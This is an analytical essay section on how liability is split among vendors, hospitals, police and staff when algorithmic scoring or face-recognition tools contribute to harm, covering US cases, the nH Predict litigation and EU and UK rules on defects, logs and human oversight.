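In an invented example, a hospital uses software that scores patients for sepsis. The vendor recommends in its manual that the alert go off at a score of 10, but the hospital has raised the threshold to 15 to reduce false alarms. A patient scores 12, so no alert goes off. A doctor, who is an independent contractor at the hospital, sees the patient's fever and low blood pressure but waits four hours before treating her. She survives with permanent kidney damage and sues the vendor, the hospital and the doctor.

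| Defendant | Her argument | Its defence |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | A better model would have scored her above 15 | At the recommended setting, this model would have caught her |
| Hospital | An alert at 10 would have led to earlier treatment | So many alerts would have gone off at 10 that staff would have ignored them |
| Doctor | The signs were visible without an alert | The hospital told staff to rely on the alerts, and none came |

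Suppose the jury awards $1 million and holds the vendor 10% responsible, the hospital 50% and the doctor 40%. The doctor can pay only $250,000. Under several liability, the patient gets $850,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full $1 million from the vendor, which could then recover $500,000 from the hospital and $250,000 from the doctor. The vendor would end up paying $250,000, though it was only 10% responsible. Texas generally applies joint liability only to defendants who are more than 50% responsible. If the jury had held the hospital 51% responsible, the patient could have collected the full award from it.

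The hospital's threshold helps the vendor because it gives the jury another cause of the harm, with a log to prove it. It also helps the vendor answer a claim of defective design, which usually requires showing that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. The vendor can say that its product already included the safer option and that a professional customer turned it off.

This defence has limits. If the patient had scored 4, no sensible threshold would have flagged her, and the dispute would be about the quality of the model. If the vendor had shipped the software with the alert set at 15, or had not warned that accuracy varies between hospitals, it would share responsibility for the setting. The hospital's best defence is a record of why it chose 15.

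The contract can change who finally pays. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), the law professor Michelle Mello advises hospitals to negotiate terms that make developers bear a fair share of liability, and to watch for disclaimers that shift it to users. She also warns that a poor, opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque one caused the harm. Tools with a human in the loop may lead to more liability for hospitals and clinicians, because a claimant can link the error to the person using the tool. If she is right, the law can create a moral crumple zone because the clinician's mistake is easier to prove.

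### An arrest based on a match alone

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

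Mr Osorio is suing the detective, Ryan Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing. The judge decided that, at this stage, the detective does not have qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated clearly established law. The judge also found good reason to believe that the detective would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Mr Osorio. No court has yet found that the detective broke the law.

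The ruling treats the match as a lead that needs corroboration, much as British guidance does. This makes the algorithm's accuracy less important to the claim against the detective, because he would have had to look for supporting evidence even if the match had been more accurate or the threshold higher.

The complaint says the police department's own policy already treated face matches as leads only, which seems to shift blame from the department to the detective. If officers routinely ignored the policy and their superiors knew, blaming him alone would be a good example of a moral crumple zone. US law makes a claim against the department harder to bring, because a city is not automatically liable for its officers' constitutional violations. The claimant has to show that a policy, a custom or seriously inadequate training caused the violation. In a similar case in Nevada, the police department's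 liability depends on training, according to *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026).

A Detroit case shows how little corroboration can be enough to protect an officer. After facial recognition software matched Porcha Woodruff, the crime victim picked her picture from a photo line-up. Police arrested her in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for ten hours. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed the claim against the officer who prepared the warrant, because Ms Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*, 2025).

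The line-up had the same weakness as the officers' visual check before Alvi Choudhury's arrest, because the software had already picked someone who resembled the suspect. A rule requiring corroboration will therefore prevent few wrongful arrests if courts accept a second opinion about the same resemblance. Phone records or proof of where the person was would be much better corroboration.

### What the 90% error rate measures

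The nH Predict tool estimates how long an older patient will need care, for example in a nursing home, after leaving hospital. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and their families allege that their insurer, UnitedHealth, used these estimates to override doctors and stop paying for care, even though it knew the model had a 90% error rate.

The complaint bases this figure on an allegation that more than 90% of the denials patients challenge are reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody has reviewed the other 99,800, so the share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

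This is the selective labels problem again. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure is probably too high for denials as a whole. But many of those who don't appeal are seriously ill or don't know they can, and their denials may be just as wrong. The 0.2% figure is also doubtful because it comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance.

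Even a reliable reversal rate would measure the insurer's decisions, not the model's error rate. Suppose the model perfectly predicts the median stay for each type of patient. Half the patients of each type will need to stay longer than that. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted day, it will cut these patients off too early, even though the model is not at fault.

The allegation about staff therefore matters more for attribution than the 90% figure. According to the complaint, managers told employees to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted days, and disciplined or fired those who deviated. If that target applied to each patient, employees could adjust a 20-day estimate by less than five hours. Any harm would then result mostly from a policy choice, and blaming the employees who followed it would be unfair.

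UnitedHealth Group denies all of this. Its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, rejects both the error rate and the alleged target, and says the reversal figure appears to come from market-wide data that include other insurers' plans. It also points out that the court has dismissed most of the original claims and has not certified the case as a class action. According to The Hospitalist, a spokesperson for naviHealth, the subsidiary that developed the tool, said the tool was not used to make coverage decisions.

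The judge let part of the case go ahead in February 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The remaining claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, rest partly on plan documents that said clinical staff would make coverage decisions. The patients could therefore win by showing that software made the decisions, even if its predictions were accurate.

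In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over internal records on whether the tool was designed to override doctors' judgement, Law360 reports. By then the litigation had lasted more than two years. Those records, along with a random sample of denials that nobody appealed, would be much better evidence of who was responsible than the 90% figure.

### Europe makes the vendor easier to sue than the hospital

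The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. The directive does not cover a wrongful arrest or an unnecessary family investigation in itself.

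Under the directive, the claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. But once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

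If the claimant proves a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume the causal link. If the case is so technically complex that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link, even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that the defect or the link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

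In Europe, the vendor in the sepsis example could still argue that the hospital's threshold shows the product was not defective. But if the court found the product defective, the vendor would have to pay the patient in full, even if the hospital had also made a mistake, and then try to recover some of the money from the hospital.

A claim that the hospital chose a bad threshold is different because it alleges fault by a user. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such claims in 2022. It would have allowed courts to order users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, to presume that a user's fault caused what the AI did. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025, so these claims depend on each member state's law. Some patients may sue the vendor because that claim is easier to prove, even when the hospital's threshold caused more of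 the harm.

### Logs and human oversight

The EU's AI Act could supply some of the missing evidence. It requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and the institutions using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must design the systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias and override the output. Institutions must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police.

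These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including many by police, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Six months is also a short time to keep evidence. Under the Product Liability Directive, people generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A hospital could meet the six-month minimum and still delete the log before a patient's lawyer asks for it.

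The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions from February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the person affected has a right to be told about it, to contest it and to have a human intervene. Similar rules apply to the police.

The definition gives institutions a reason to add a reviewer. If a court accepted a reviewer who approves every flag in 20 seconds as meaningful involvement, the person affected would lose these protections and the reviewer could be blamed. The Act sets no minimum review time, and much depends on how regulators and courts apply the test. They could look at how often reviewers disagree with the tool, what other information reviewers have, and whether anyone has been punished for overriding it.

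In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides whether to grant the loan. A vendor whose customers follow its scores almost automatically might therefore have duties that it thought only its customers had.

### The records that apportionment needs

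An institution that wants to know who contributed to a harm, or may have to prove it, needs at least these records:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Score | Whether a different threshold would have changed the flag |
| Model version | Which model to rerun, and whether a better one was available |
| Threshold and the reasons for it | Which errors officials expected and how they weighed them |
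| Review time, and what was on the screen | Whether the operator had a fair chance to notice the mistake |
| Approval or override, with the operator's first answer if they gave one | Whether the tool changed the decision |
| Outcome, including for a sample of unflagged cases | Whether the decision was wrong, and how many errors nobody noticed |

Most of this costs little to store. Institutions probably lack a record of the reasons for the threshold more often than any other record, and those reasons are hard to reconstruct honestly after someone has been hurt. Sampling unflagged cases takes staff time and may reveal mistakes that nobody would otherwise have found.

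Institutions also have a reason not to keep good records, because the officials who set the threshold could be found liable on the same evidence that clears an operator. Mello advises hospitals to document which version of a tool they use, but her point about opaque models suggests that not knowing can sometimes be legally safer. The EU directive partly corrects this for vendors, since courts presume a defect when a vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence. No equivalent EU rule covers a hospital or a police force that cannot explain its threshold.
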